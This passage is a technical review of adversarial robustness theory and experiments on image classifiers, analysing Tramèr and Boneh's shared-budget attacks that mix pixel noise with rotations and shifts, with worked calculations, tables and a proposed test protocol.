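Theorem 4 does not quantify the difference between the two error rates, which can range from negligible to very large. One example is a classifier with w₀ = 1.01 and all other weights equal to 1, with N = 49, α = 2 and a full noise loss of 3. A mixture beats noise alone only if the swap causes a loss of more than 2/49 of 3, or about 0.12. Since the weights differ by only 0.01, x₀ would have to differ from a weak feature by more than 12. This happens for fewer than one input in 10²⁰, so the theorem holds for this classifier, but the difference is too small to matter in practice.

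Now take 10,000 weak features with weight 0.02 each and a strong feature with weight 1, again with N = 49 and α = 2. The noise radius is 0.016, which is 0.8η. Together the weighted weak features contribute 4 to the margin on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and noise at full budget costs about 3.2. Approximating each margin by a Gaussian gives these error rates:

| Attack | Error rate |
|---|---|
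| None | 1% |
| Noise alone | 19% |
| Swap alone | 18% |
| Union | 22% |
| 9 positions for the swap, and the remaining 82% of the budget for noise | 50% |

The last row uses the same split on every input. An adversary who chooses the split separately for each input would do at least as well, so the gap for this classifier is at least about 28 percentage points. Tramèr and Boneh do not report such a calculation for linear classifiers.

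### Scaling the shift or the angle instead

If we scale the shift in pixels, as Tramèr and Boneh do in their experiments, a small shift uses up more of the budget and leaves less for noise. With a limit of ±3 pixels, a one-pixel shift takes a third of the budget rather than 18%. For the classifier with 10,000 weak features, the difference is noticeable but does not close the gap:

| Shift used in the mixture | Error rate, counting positions | Error rate, counting pixels |
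|---|---|---|
| ±1 pixel | 50% | 41% |
| ±2 pixels | 39% | 30% |

The proof also holds after the change of units if the limit is at least 2 pixels. With a limit of 3 pixels, the attacker can use a third of the budget for the worst swap with an adjacent feature and two thirds for noise, for a total loss of 5A/3.

With a limit of 1 pixel, however, the theorem fails. The smallest shift is one whole pixel, which uses the entire budget, so the attacker can either shift the image or add noise, but not both. The shared-budget adversary is therefore exactly as strong as the union adversary. If we count positions instead, the same limit gives N = 9, and the theorem applies.

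For fractional shifts, the result depends on how the attack fills in pixel values. If each new pixel copies the nearest old one, a shift of just over half a pixel moves the picture by a whole pixel. The attacker then has almost half of the budget left for noise, and the theorem holds again even with a limit of 1 pixel.

Engstrom and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring pixels. An image shifted by a fraction t of a pixel along one axis is therefore 1−t times the original plus t times the image shifted by one pixel. A linear classifier's loss grows in proportion to t, so a mixture gains nothing when the limit is 1 pixel along one axis. With a larger limit, the steps in D(β) become ramps, and a mixture can gain if the loss rises faster at the start than on average over the full range.

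Rotations behave differently from shifts. A feature r pixels from the centre moves along an arc of length rθ, with θ in radians. At 10 pixels from the centre, a 30° rotation moves it 5.2 pixels, and a rotation of about 6°, a fifth of the 30° budget, moves it one pixel. The number of positions along the arc grows roughly in proportion to the angle, so for rotations alone the two ways of measuring the budget nearly agree. A feature at the centre never moves, and the theorem does not apply in that case.

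The swap is also a simplification whichever unit we use. A real shift or rotation moves every pixel, and an adversary who can see the input can exploit the values of its weak features. If the weights on those features differ, rearranging their values also changes the margin, so the model may understate how much a real shift can affect a linear classifier.

### Which linear classifiers are safe

If a classifier has the same weight at every position x₀ can reach, the factor w₀ − w_i is zero and swaps have no effect. The RT adversary then has no power, as Rowe and colleagues note in one of their proofs. The shared-budget adversary can do no better than use its whole budget for noise, so its error rate equals that of the union adversary. The common weight can also be zero, in which case the classifier ignores every position x₀ can reach.

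In the two-class model, this is nearly the only way to be safe on all inputs. If some position within reach of less than the full budget has a weight different from w₀, and the classifier also uses at least one feature outside the attack's reach, the construction in the proof produces inputs that withstand each attack alone but not a mixture.

Small differences in weight are harmless if the features have a limited range. If no two features of an input differ by more than 1, a swap causes a loss of at most |w₀ − w_i| and uses at least 2/N of the budget. If every such difference in weight is at most 2A/N, where A is the full noise loss, no mixture causes a greater loss than noise alone. For N = 49, the weights that a swap can reach may therefore differ from w₀ by up to about 4% of A.

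A linear classifier with equal weights, however, can use only the mean brightness of an image. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) studies linear classifiers that must give an image and all its circular shifts the same label. In a circular shift, pixels that leave the image on one side reappear on the other. The average score of an image over all its shifts depends only on the sum of its pixels and the sum of the weights. For weight vectors of a fixed length, equal weights make this average as large as possible and remove all variation between shifts. The classifier with the widest gap between the classes therefore has equal weights. If the ranges of mean brightness in the two classes overlap, no linear classifier can separate all the shifted images.

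Their simplest example has one image in each class, a white dot (+1) or a black dot (−1) on a grey background (0). If the dot never moves, a linear classifier can separate the two images with a gap of 2 in l_2 distance. If it must also classify every shifted copy correctly, the gap shrinks to 2/√d, where d is the number of pixels. For a 28 by 28 pixel image, this is 2/28, or about 0.07.

We can work out from the formula for the margin loss that robustness to l_inf noise falls even more. A classifier that looks only at the dot's original pixel withstands any l_inf radius below 1. With equal weights on all 784 pixels, the noise adds up, and a radius of 1/784 (about 0.0013) is enough to reach the boundary. Robustness to l_1 noise doesn't change, because the largest weight is the same relative to the margin.

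In the two-class model, a classifier with equal weights on 49 positions adds the strong feature to 48 weak ones. The sum of those 48 has a standard deviation of about 7, much larger than the strong feature's signal of size 1. The classifier then depends on the many weak features that the geometric attack can't reach, and l_inf noise can reverse all of them.

### Robustness to each attack separately

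Even without mixtures, no classifier of any kind can do well against both attacks in this model if the budgets are large enough. This is Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 2. For l_inf noise of radius 2η and an RT budget of N, the average of a classifier's two error rates is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N),

where O(1/√N) stands for a term that shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √N. A classifier that always answers +1 has an error rate of 50% against each attack, so for large N no classifier can do much better than that.

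As in the proof for l_1 and l_inf noise, attacks on opposite classes lead to almost the same inputs.

1. The noise again reverses the weak features of class +1, while the strong feature still mostly indicates +1.
2. An RT adversary starts from class −1 and swaps x₀ into one of the N positions at random. One unusual value is hard to notice among N ordinary ones. The result differs from an input in which every feature is weak by a total variation distance of order 1/√N. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.
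3. The same would be true if x₀ had indicated +1 before the swap. The adversary can therefore undo the hiding as if it had. It picks one of the N positions, favouring values that would be plausible for a strong feature of class +1, and swaps that value into position 0.
4. The result looks almost like the noisy input from class +1. Since a classifier can hardly tell the two apart, its accuracies against the two attacks add up to little more than 100%.

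In effect, the adversary moves a weak feature with a misleading value into the strong feature's usual position. The two swaps together still move x₀ to one of only N positions, so they stay within the budget.

Tramèr and Boneh consider an example with at least 200 weak features, α = 2 and N = 49. The classifier sign(x₀) has an error rate of at most 8% against the noise, which can lower the mean of x₀ from 1 to no less than about 0.72. A classifier that ignores the 49 positions and adds up the remaining features has an error rate of at most 5% against the RT attack. Their lower bound of about 42.5% on the average error of any single classifier uses a total variation distance estimated from 100,000 random samples, so it is not proven for N = 49.

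*Can we have it all?* also proves a quantitative trade-off between robustness to spatial changes and robustness to pixel noise, again in a simple statistical setting.

The union adversary's error rate is at least the average of the two separate attacks' error rates, so at Tramèr and Boneh's settings it is also at least about 42.5%, which leaves little robustness for a mixture of the attacks to remove. But Theorem 4 holds for any noise radius and any N above 2, including budgets at which a classifier can withstand both attacks on most inputs. For example, at a noise radius of 0.8η, the classifier with 10,000 weak features is correct on 78% of inputs against the union adversary, but on at most about half when the adversary can split the budget.

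## Non-linear classifiers under two kinds of pixel noise

Claim 3 guarantees that linear classifiers are robust to every split between two kinds of pixel noise, but this guarantee does not extend to non-linear classifiers. A hypothetical two-pixel example shows why. The input lies at the origin, and the attacker has l_1 noise of radius 1 and l_inf noise of radius 0.6. The classifier is correct everywhere except in a disc of radius 0.03 around (0.78, 0.27).

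- The disc lies outside the l_1 ball. The coordinates of its centre add up to 1.05, and they add up to more than 1 everywhere in the disc.
- It lies outside the l_inf ball, because its first coordinate is never below 0.75.
- It lies inside the convex hull of the two balls. On this side, the edge of the hull runs from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.6) along the line 3x₁ + 2x₂ = 3, and 3x₁ + 2x₂ stays below 2.99 throughout the disc.

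Neither l_1 noise nor l_inf noise can reach the disc alone. An even split of the budget gives the attacker an l_1 radius of 0.5 and an l_inf radius of 0.3. The attacker can move by (0.48, 0) with the l_1 noise and by (0.3, 0.27) with the l_inf noise. Together, these moves reach the centre of the disc. Any split with 45% to 75% of the budget on l_1 noise can reach the same point. A linear classifier can't have such a disc, because its boundary is straight.

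In two dimensions, the hull is only slightly larger than the union of the balls. The nearest point outside the union is 0.72 from the input, and the nearest point outside the hull is 0.83 away. For CIFAR-10 images with the usual budgets, these distances are about 0.22 and 0.61, so there is a much larger region inside the hull but outside both balls where a network can fail.

### Theorem 11

The disc is a contrived flaw in one classifier. In Theorem 11 of their paper, Tramèr and Boneh describe data on which every classifier fails against a split budget, although some classifiers have a degree of robustness to the union. They use the two-class model with at least 200 weak features, α = 2 (so η = 2/√d) and a strong feature x₀ that matches the label with probability 97.7%. The noise budgets are ε_inf = 3/√d, which is 1.5η, and ε_1 = 3. With these settings:

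- there is a non-linear classifier with an error rate of at most 35% against the union adversary;
- every classifier has an error rate of at least 50% against the shared-budget adversary.

To prove the second part, Tramèr and Boneh put β = 2/3 of the budget into l_inf noise and the remaining third into l_1 noise, which gives an l_inf radius of η = 2/√d and an l_1 radius of 1. The l_1 noise moves x₀ from 1 or −1 to 0. The l_inf noise shifts every weak feature by η against the label, so that its mean becomes 0. Inputs from both classes now have the same distribution, so any classifier is right half the time.

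For the first part, they use the classifier

g(x) = sign( 3·sign(x₀) + (2/√d)·Σ x_i ),

where the sum runs over the weak features. Let X be the weak features' contribution to the margin, y·(2/√d)·Σ x_i. It has a Gaussian distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The margin is 3 + X if x₀ equals y, and −3 + X if it doesn't. Without an attack, the accuracy is therefore

0.977 × P(X > −3) + 0.023 × P(X > 3) ≈ 0.977 × 0.9998 + 0.023 × 0.691 ≈ 99.3%.

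Suppose x₀ equals y. The l_inf attack shifts each weak feature by 3/√d, which lowers X by 6 and leaves a margin of X − 3. It can't change the sign of x₀, because its radius is at most 0.21. The l_1 attack does better by flipping x₀, which also lowers the margin by 6. Pushing x₀ further has no effect, so the rest of the budget is useful only on weak features, which have little weight.

The sign function limits how much the l_1 attack can lower the margin. If the classifier used 3x₀ instead of 3·sign(x₀), the attack could move x₀ from 1 to −2 and lower the margin by 9. With 200 weak features, the classifier would then be right on only about 16% of inputs.

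Tramèr and Boneh assume that flipping x₀ costs 2 units of l_1 noise. The last unit then lowers the margin by another 2/√d, so the classifier withstands both attacks if X exceeds 3 + 2/√d. For d = 200, this gives

0.977 × P(X > 3.14) ≈ 0.977 × 0.666 ≈ 65%.

But the attacker only has to push x₀ just past zero, which uses slightly more than 1 unit of the budget. Almost 2 units remain for the weak features, so X has to exceed 3 + 4/√d, which is 3.28 at d = 200. The classifier's accuracy is then about 62.5%, and its error rate is slightly above the stated 35%. The theorem is still correct, because changing the weight on sign(x₀) from 3 to 3 − 2/√d makes the two attacks equally strong and restores the 65% accuracy. With about 740 or more weak features, the original weight is good enough.

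No classifier could do much better against the union at these budgets. After l_inf noise on class +1 and a full flip of x₀ on class −1, the strong feature has the same distribution in both classes. The average of the weak features differs between the classes by only one standard deviation, which is enough to tell them apart about 69% of the time.

A linear classifier can reach 50% accuracy against the union only by ignoring its input. By Claim 3, its error rate against the union equals its error rate against the shared-budget adversary, which is at least 50% here. Giving x₀ a weight of 2.15 makes the two single attacks equally strong at d = 200, and the classifier is then right on about 43% of inputs.

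### How the split defeats the classifier

The 50% bound applies to all classifiers, and g does far worse. The table shows g's accuracy at d = 200, with the original weight of 3, when the attacker uses the same split on every input. The margin losses are for inputs with x₀ = y, which have an average margin of 7.

| Share of budget on l_1 noise | l_1 radius | l_inf radius | Can flip x₀ | Margin loss | Accuracy |
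|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.212 | no | 6.00 | 68% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.170 | no | 4.88 | 84% |
| 33% | 1 | 0.141 | yes | 10.02 | 7% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.106 | yes | 9.09 | 15% |
| 75% | 2.25 | 0.053 | yes | 7.68 | 37% |
| 100% | 3 | 0 | yes | 6.28 | 64% |

A third of the l_1 budget can lower the margin nearly as much as the full budget can. The attacker can use the other two thirds of the shared budget for l_inf noise, which lowers the margin by another 4. As with an RT swap on a linear classifier, the margin loss rises steeply at small β, so the condition D(β) ≤ β·D(1) fails.

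We can also see the problem by plotting x₀ against X for class +1. A typical input is at (1, 4). The l_inf attack moves it to about (1, −2), where the classifier is still correct because x₀ is positive and X is above −3. The l_1 attack can move it to (−2, 4), where the classifier is correct because X is above 3. The straight line between these two points passes through (0, 0). Just past there, towards (−2, 4), x₀ is negative and X is far below 3, so the classifier is wrong. The mixture lands in this notch in the region where the classifier is correct.

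### Budgets that defeat even the union

Theorem 11 depends on its particular budgets. Theorem 1, the impossibility result for the union adversary, assumes ε_inf = 2η and ε_1 = 2. These budgets are large enough for l_inf noise to reverse all the weak features and for l_1 noise to reverse x₀, so no classifier can do better than chance against this adversary.

Tramèr and Boneh note that the argument extends to other pairs of dual norms. Reversing all d weak features requires noise with an l_p size of 2α·d^(1/p − 1/2), whereas reversing x₀ requires a size of 2 in every norm. With α = 2 and 10,000 weak features, the noise needed to reverse the weak features has size 0.4 in the l_4 norm but 40 in its dual, the l_4/3 norm. In the l_2 norm, which is its own dual, the size is 4 for any number of weak features, so this trade-off does not arise.

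In Theorem 11, the l_inf budget is only 1.5η. It can move the mean of a weak feature from η to −η/2 but not all the way to −η, and this is why a classifier can do better than chance against the union. A mixture doesn't have to reverse anything. It only has to move every feature to the midpoint between the classes, which takes a fraction η/ε_inf of the l_inf budget and a fraction 1/ε_1 of the l_1 budget. The shared-budget adversary can therefore erase the label whenever

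η/ε_inf + 1/ε_1 ≤ 1.

The budgets in both theorems satisfy this exactly, with 1/2 + 1/2 in Theorem 1 and 2/3 + 1/3 in Theorem 11.

Other budgets on the same line produce a much wider gap than the one in Theorem 11. One example, which is not in the paper, has ε_inf = 3η and ε_1 = 1.5, again with α = 2 and d = 200. The l_inf noise can now reverse the weak features completely, but the l_1 noise can only move x₀ from 1 to −0.5. A classifier can exploit this by using the sign of x₀ when |x₀| > 0.55 and the sign of the sum of the weak features otherwise.

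Under l_inf noise, a correct x₀ stays at 0.57 or more, so the rule still gives the right answer. Under l_1 noise, the attacker can move x₀ into the middle range using 0.45 of the budget, but can't push it below −0.55. The remaining 1.05 hardly changes the sum of the weak features, which has a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 14, so the classifier is right on about 95% of inputs against the union adversary. But no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy against the shared-budget adversary, who puts a third of the budget into l_inf noise and two thirds into l_1 noise.

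All these constructions depend on one feature that l_1 noise can flip by concentrating its budget there. Ordinary image networks seem to be vulnerable to l_1 noise even without such concentration. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do l_1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how far an l_1 attack may change any single pixel value. They tested three attacks on six networks trained without adversarial examples, with l_1 budgets of 4 on CIFAR images and 20 on ImageNet. In all 18 cases, the attack kept at least 95% of its success under a limit of 32/255 (about 0.13) or less.

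In the two-class model, any limit below 1 would prevent the flip and make l_1 noise almost harmless. But adversarially trained networks varied more in how well they withstood the limited attacks. Shirian and colleagues tested only perturbations inside both an l_1 ball and an l_inf ball, so their results don't directly apply to mixtures.

### Linearity near an input

Tramèr and Boneh write that the proof of Claim 3 extends to models that are locally linear within the two balls around each data point. Taken literally, this condition is too weak. In the disc example, suppose the margin is 2 − x₁ outside the disc and negative inside it. The margin is then linear and at least 1 on both balls, but an even split still fools the classifier. The proof treats the damage from a mixture as a weighted average of the damage from its two parts. This requires the same linear formula to hold at the mixture,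 which may lie outside both balls, so the classifier must be linear on the convex hull of the two balls.

Linearity on the hull is sufficient, but not necessary, to ensure that mixing the two kinds of noise gives an attacker no advantage over using them separately. Every split of the budget between them fails if the region around the input where the classifier is correct contains the hull, and any convex region that contains both balls also contains the hull. For example, a classifier that is correct inside a large circle and wrong outside it has a curved boundary, but it is no more vulnerable to mixtures than to the two kinds of noise used separately.

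For ReLU networks, a version of the condition involves only the two balls. Each neuron in a ReLU network passes on its input if this is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so the network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, point out that the inputs with the same pattern of active neurons form a convex polyhedron. If both balls lie in one such polyhedron, so does their convex hull. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* builds certificates on the same kind of linear region.

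In practice, these regions are far too small. Lee and colleagues measured them for a four-layer network on the 10,000 MNIST test digits. For the median digit, the largest l_1 ball that fits inside its region has a radius of 0.0053, about 1,900 times smaller than the l_1 budget of 10 in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments. The median l_2 radius is 0.0006. An l_inf ball contains the l_2 ball of the same radius, so the median l_inf radius is at most 0.0006, while the l_inf budget is 0.3. A training method that enlarges the regions raised the median l_1 radius to 0.16 and lowered accuracy by one percentage point, but the largest radius for any digit was still only 2.2.

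*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* conjectures that the guarantee on the hull holds approximately for networks, and notes that typical ReLU networks are piecewise linear. With pieces this small, the conjecture can hold only if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes or the correct region is close to convex for some other reason.

The paper's own measurements give it some support. Fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network for three passes through the training data, using only l_1 and l_inf attacks, raised its accuracy against l_2 noise of radius 0.5 from 60% to 68%. Methods that also trained on l_2 attacks reached about the same accuracy. The l_2 ball of radius 0.5 extends beyond the union of the l_1 and l_inf balls but fits inside their hull. However, it leaves out much of the hull. With an l_1 budget of 12, an even split can change six pixel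 values by 1 each, and that change alone has an l_2 size of about 2.4, well above the tested 0.5.

### Measuring it on a trained network

A non-linear network can withstand every split of the budget if it is close enough to linear, relative to the margin that each attack alone leaves. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) measures the departure from linearity as the largest difference, over all perturbations r in a ball, between the network's loss at x + r and the linear prediction from its gradient at x. Suppose we knew the same quantity for the margin over the whole hull, and call it γ. If every single attack leaves a margin of at least t, then every mixture leaves at least t − 2γ, where we subtract γ once for the error of the linear prediction at the mixture and once for the errors at its two parts. A network therefore withstands every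 split if it keeps a margin of more than 2γ against each attack alone.

Qin and colleagues measured the loss only on the l_inf ball of radius 8/255, for CIFAR-10 networks. Its largest departure from linearity was around 10 after adversarial training with one or two attack steps, and around 0.1 with four or more. They searched for this maximum with 50 steps of a gradient attack, so the true values may be higher. The results also don't cover the large changes to single pixels that l_1 noise allows.

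Another measure comes closer to what a mixture requires. It takes two perturbations r₁ and r₂ and compares the loss at their weighted average with the weighted average of their losses:

| α·L(x + r₁) + (1−α)·L(x + r₂) − L(x + αr₁ + (1−α)r₂) |².

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that, on 10,000 ImageNet images, this error was about two orders of magnitude smaller for two networks trained to be robust than for an ordinary one. But the measure averages over random perturbations, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one. Even in two dimensions, a random point in the hull would land in the misclassified disc only about once in 850 tries.

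To check the guarantee, researchers would have to search over r₁ in one ball, r₂ in the other, and the split between them for the mixture whose margin falls furthest below the smaller of the two single-attack margins. They should use inputs that withstand each attack alone. A single misclassified mixture would prove that the correct region doesn't contain the hull, but a failed search would leave the question open. Tramèr and Boneh ran a simpler version of this test, using an attack that updates l_1 and l_inf noise in turn. They found the three-point drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, which they regard as consistent with local linearity.

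## Image networks attacked with a split budget

In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh also tested the shared-budget adversary on trained image networks. They compared each network's accuracy against the union adversary with its accuracy against an attack that splits the budget. Their noise radii are smaller than those now common on CIFAR-10, and stronger l_1 attacks have appeared since, so the figures are best treated as a dated example.

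### Training against two attacks

The MNIST network is small, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 1,024 units. The CIFAR-10 network is a much larger wide residual network. Both designs come from Mądry and colleagues. The budgets are those given earlier, such as an l_inf radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10.

With several perturbation types, adversarial training needs a rule for combining them. At each training step, Tramèr and Boneh run one attack per type, which gives a perturbed image A_k(x) for each type k. They then use one of two strategies:

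- "max" trains only on the perturbed image with the highest loss, so it minimises E[ max over k of L(θ, A_k(x), y) ];
- "avg" trains on all n of them, so it minimises E[ (1/n) Σ L(θ, A_k(x), y) ].

The "max" strategy targets the error rate against the union adversary, and "avg" targets the average error rate over the separate attacks. Neither strategy trains the network on mixtures of attacks.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test images. The gradient-based noise attacks ran for 100 steps from 40 random starts on MNIST and from 20 on CIFAR-10. The RT attack tried every rotation and shift on a grid. An image counts as robust to the union only if it withstands every attack of both types. In the table, "second attack" means the attack listed after l_inf in the first column.

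| Attacks | Trained on | No attack | l_inf | Second attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l_inf and RT | l_inf | 99.1 | 91.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| | RT | 99.3 | 0.0 | 94.6 | 0.0 |
| | both, "avg" | 99.2 | 88.2 | 86.4 | 82.9 |
| | both, "max" | 98.9 | 89.6 | 85.6 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-10, l_inf and RT | l_inf | 92.0 | 71.0 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| | RT | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 0.0 |
| | both, "avg" | 93.6 | 67.8 | 78.2 | 65.2 |
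| | both, "max" | 93.1 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 65.7 |
| CIFAR-10, l_inf and l_1 | l_inf | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| | l_1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| | both, "avg" | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| | both, "max" | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training on both attacks works far better than training on only one, but accuracy is still 5 to 8 points lower than it could be without a trade-off between them. On MNIST, for example, networks trained separately on each attack reach 91.4% and 94.6%, so a single network without any trade-off could reach up to 91.4% against the union of the two attacks. The best one reached 83.8%. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained on both attacks classified every training image correctly, which may mean that they partly memorised the images because they didn't learn features that resist both attacks.

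Most images that withstand one attack also withstand the other. For the "max" network trained on l_inf and l_1 noise, only 6% of the images withstand exactly one of the two.

### How the split attack works

For l_inf noise with a rotation and shift, the published code of Tramèr and Boneh proceeds as follows:

1. Draw β at random between 0 and 1 for each image, with every value equally likely.
2. Shrink the RT limits to 30β degrees and 3β pixels, and the noise radius to (1−β)ε.
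3. Draw a random rotation and shift within these limits.
4. Start from random noise within the reduced radius. At each step, compute how the margin of the rotated image depends on each pixel, move the noise in the harmful direction, and cut it back to the radius and the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other rotations and shifts, and keep the result that fools the network. If several do, or none does, keep the one with the highest loss.
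6. Optionally, start again with a new β.

The code adds noise to the image, then rotates the result. Interpolation averages neighbouring noise values, so the noise stays within the radius but can't take every form that noise added after the rotation could. An attacker who rotates first is therefore at least as strong, and the accuracies below are also upper bounds on accuracy against that attacker.

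Mixing l_inf and l_1 noise requires a different search, because both parts change pixel values. The attack updates two perturbations in turn. Each update uses the gradient at the image with both perturbations added, so the l_1 update accounts for the current l_inf perturbation. The l_1 updates use a method that Tramèr and Boneh call SLIDE, which changes a chosen share of the pixel values at each step, such as the 1% with the steepest gradients. Ordinary steepest descent under an l_1 limit changes only one value per step, which is very slow.

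### The results

Tramèr and Boneh ran the split attack on three networks trained with the "max" strategy:

| Data set | Attacks | Accuracy, union | Accuracy, split budget | Drop in points | Drop as a share of robust images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l_inf and RT | 83.8% | 62.6% | 21.2 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | l_inf and RT | 65.7% | 56.0% | 9.7 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | l_inf and l_1 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 3.1 | 5% |

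A quarter of the MNIST digits that withstood each attack alone failed when the attacker could split the budget between them. This agrees with Theorem 4, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers in the two-class model and scales the number of positions instead of the angle and shift.

The two drops for RT mixtures are too large to be chance. A weak search for single attacks is also unlikely to explain them. The union's RT attack covered all 775 grid points, so it could miss only transformations between them, and the noise attack had many restarts.

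Tramèr and Boneh did not train any network on split attacks, so their results do not show how much of the lost accuracy such training could recover.

In a footnote, Tramèr and Boneh describe a CIFAR-10 classifier that could defend well against separate attacks but fail badly on mixtures. It checks for the black areas that rotating or shifting an image exposes at its edges. If it finds them, it passes the image to the RT-trained network, and otherwise to the l_inf-trained one. Against separate attacks, it would match the accuracy of the better specialist each time, 71.0% for noise and 82.5% for RT attacks. But if an attacker combined a small rotation with a little noise, the classifier would pass the image to the RT-trained network, which has 0% accuracy against noise at full radius. Tramèr and Boneh did not test the classifier on mixtures, but it would probably do very badly even with half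 the noise.

### The three-point drop for two kinds of noise

In the last row of the table, the network classified 611 images correctly under the union and 580 under the split attack. Tramèr and Boneh read this row as evidence that mixtures of pixel noise are no stronger than the union. Claim 3 would predict that if the network were close to linear, but the measurement doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The shared-budget set includes the union, so under ideal attacks accuracy would stay the same if mixing added nothing and fall otherwise.

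Each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Both attacks were presumably run on the same 1,000 images, because the evaluation code of Tramèr and Boneh always takes the first images of the test set. The standard error of the 3.1-point drop therefore depends on how many images changed from correct to incorrect or back. If the split attack broke 31 new images and missed none that the union attacks had broken, the standard error is only 0.55 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of newly broken images runs from about 2.2% to 4.4%. If the two accuracies came from different samples of images, the standard error of the drop would be 2.2 points, and the drop could easily be chance.

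The figure of 31 may be a net difference, because neither the paper nor the code shows that the split results include the union attacks' successes. For example, the split attack might have broken 61 new images and missed 30 that the union attacks broke. The drop would still exceed three standard errors in that case, and it would fall within two only if the split attack had missed more than about 100 such images. The drop is therefore probably real for this network. The paper does not report the spread across training runs, so another network trained in the same way could show a larger or smaller drop.

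A real drop can still have several causes:

- The network may be non-linear enough to misclassify some images inside the convex hull of the two noise balls but outside both balls. This would be a true weakness to mixtures.
- Pixel values have a limited range, which can make a split stronger than either attack alone even for a linear classifier.
- The split attack may simply have searched harder, and found images that a better single attack would also have broken.

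This reference's own rough estimate of the range effect assumes a linear classifier on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The sizes of its weights follow an exponential distribution, and each value's room to move is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At these budgets, the two single attacks cause nearly the same margin loss, and an even split causes about 3% more. The union attacks lowered the real network's accuracy by 30 points, from 91.2% to 61.1%. If the number of misclassified images grew in proportion to the margin loss, a further 3% would add about one error per hundred images. The pixel range might then account for a third of the further drop caused by splitting the budget, but different weights would give different estimates.

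A more thorough search is harder to rule out as the reason for the lower accuracy under the split attack. In the code, the split attack updates each kind of noise as often as a single attack would, so it takes twice as many gradient steps per start. The l_1 attacks in the union were also not the best possible. On the "max" network, SLIDE alone left 63.1% accuracy, and adding two other l_1 attacks lowered this to 62.5%. Croce and Hein's later l_1 attack was stronger than SLIDE on most of the networks they tested, and a similar gain on this network could account for much or all of the split attack's advantage over the union. But the split attack used the same l_1 updates, so improving them would probably let it break more images as well.

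The published code contains no script for the split-budget experiment. The numbers of β values and restarts are therefore unknown, and the published material does not show how thorough the search for mixtures was.

### Gradient masking on MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh left out mixtures of pixel noise on MNIST because of gradient masking. This occurs when the slope of a network's loss doesn't point an attacker toward harmful perturbations, even though they exist nearby. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, and the network looks more robust than it is.

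Tramèr and Boneh inspected the first-layer filters of the l_inf-trained network and found the cause there. Nearly all the filters have very small weights. Three have a single large weight and compute either α·max(0, x − 0.3) or α·max(0, x − 0.7) for a pixel value x, with α a positive constant. Most MNIST pixels are either 0 (black) or 1 (white). These three filters defend well against l_inf noise of radius 0.3, because it can't raise a black pixel above 0.3 or lower a white one below 0.7, and so can't switch any of them on or off.

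An l_1 or l_2 attacker could raise a few black pixels to 1 and switch the filters on. But at x = 0 both formulas are flat, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels to raise. Gradient-free attacks avoid this problem because they use only the network's predicted label. They try changed images and look for a misclassified one close to the original.

The table compares accuracies in per cent. The standard gradient attack is SLIDE for l_1 noise and projected gradient descent for l_2 noise, which moves along the gradient and returns to the ball after each step. The last column adds another gradient-based attack for each norm.

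| MNIST network trained on | Noise | Standard gradient attack | Gradient-free attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_inf | l_1 | 66.9 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| l_inf | l_2 | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| l_2 | l_2 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 |
| l_inf, l_1 and l_2, "max" | l_1 | 72.1 | 69.6 | 62.6 |
| l_inf, l_1 and l_2, "max" | l_2 | 75.7 | 59.7 | 56.0 |

The l_inf-trained network has almost no robustness to l_2 noise, though under the gradient attack it looks more robust than the network trained on l_2 noise. Adversarial training with gradient attacks can therefore reward a network for masking its gradients, and this seems to have happened when Tramèr and Boneh trained on all three kinds of noise. Those networks also learned threshold filters. Against the union of the three, the "max" network kept 52.4% accuracy and the "avg" network 49.9%.

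A split attack that alternates between updating l_1 and l_inf noise relies on gradients for both. On these networks, the l_1 part would rarely find the right pixels, so high accuracy against the mixture would be weak evidence of robustness.

On CIFAR-10 there is no such sign of masking. The gradient-free l_1 attack was much weaker than SLIDE, leaving the "max" network with 83.4% accuracy. A NeurIPS reviewer of Tramèr and Boneh's paper also saw no masking there and suggested that some of the results may be artifacts of MNIST.

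Threshold filters might also help explain why the RT mixture did more damage on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Rotating a digit turns some pixels along its edges grey through interpolation. A pixel at 0.25 needs only 0.05 of noise to reach the threshold at 0.3, while a black pixel needs the whole noise budget. But Tramèr and Boneh do not report whether the network trained on l_inf noise and RT attacks has these filters, so this is a guess.

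### A protocol for split-budget tests

*MultiRobustBench*, a later leaderboard for robustness to multiple attacks, covers unions of attacks and attacks the trainer did not foresee. Newer measurements with a shared budget may exist, but the literature from 2024 to 2026 was not searched for them or for replications of the 2019 results.

The weaknesses of the 2019 experiment suggest how to run a better one:

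1. State what a fraction of each budget means. For RT attacks, say whether β scales the angle and shift or the number of positions.
2. Run all the single attacks first, including gradient-free ones, and record the result for each image. Only the images that withstand everything need the split attack.
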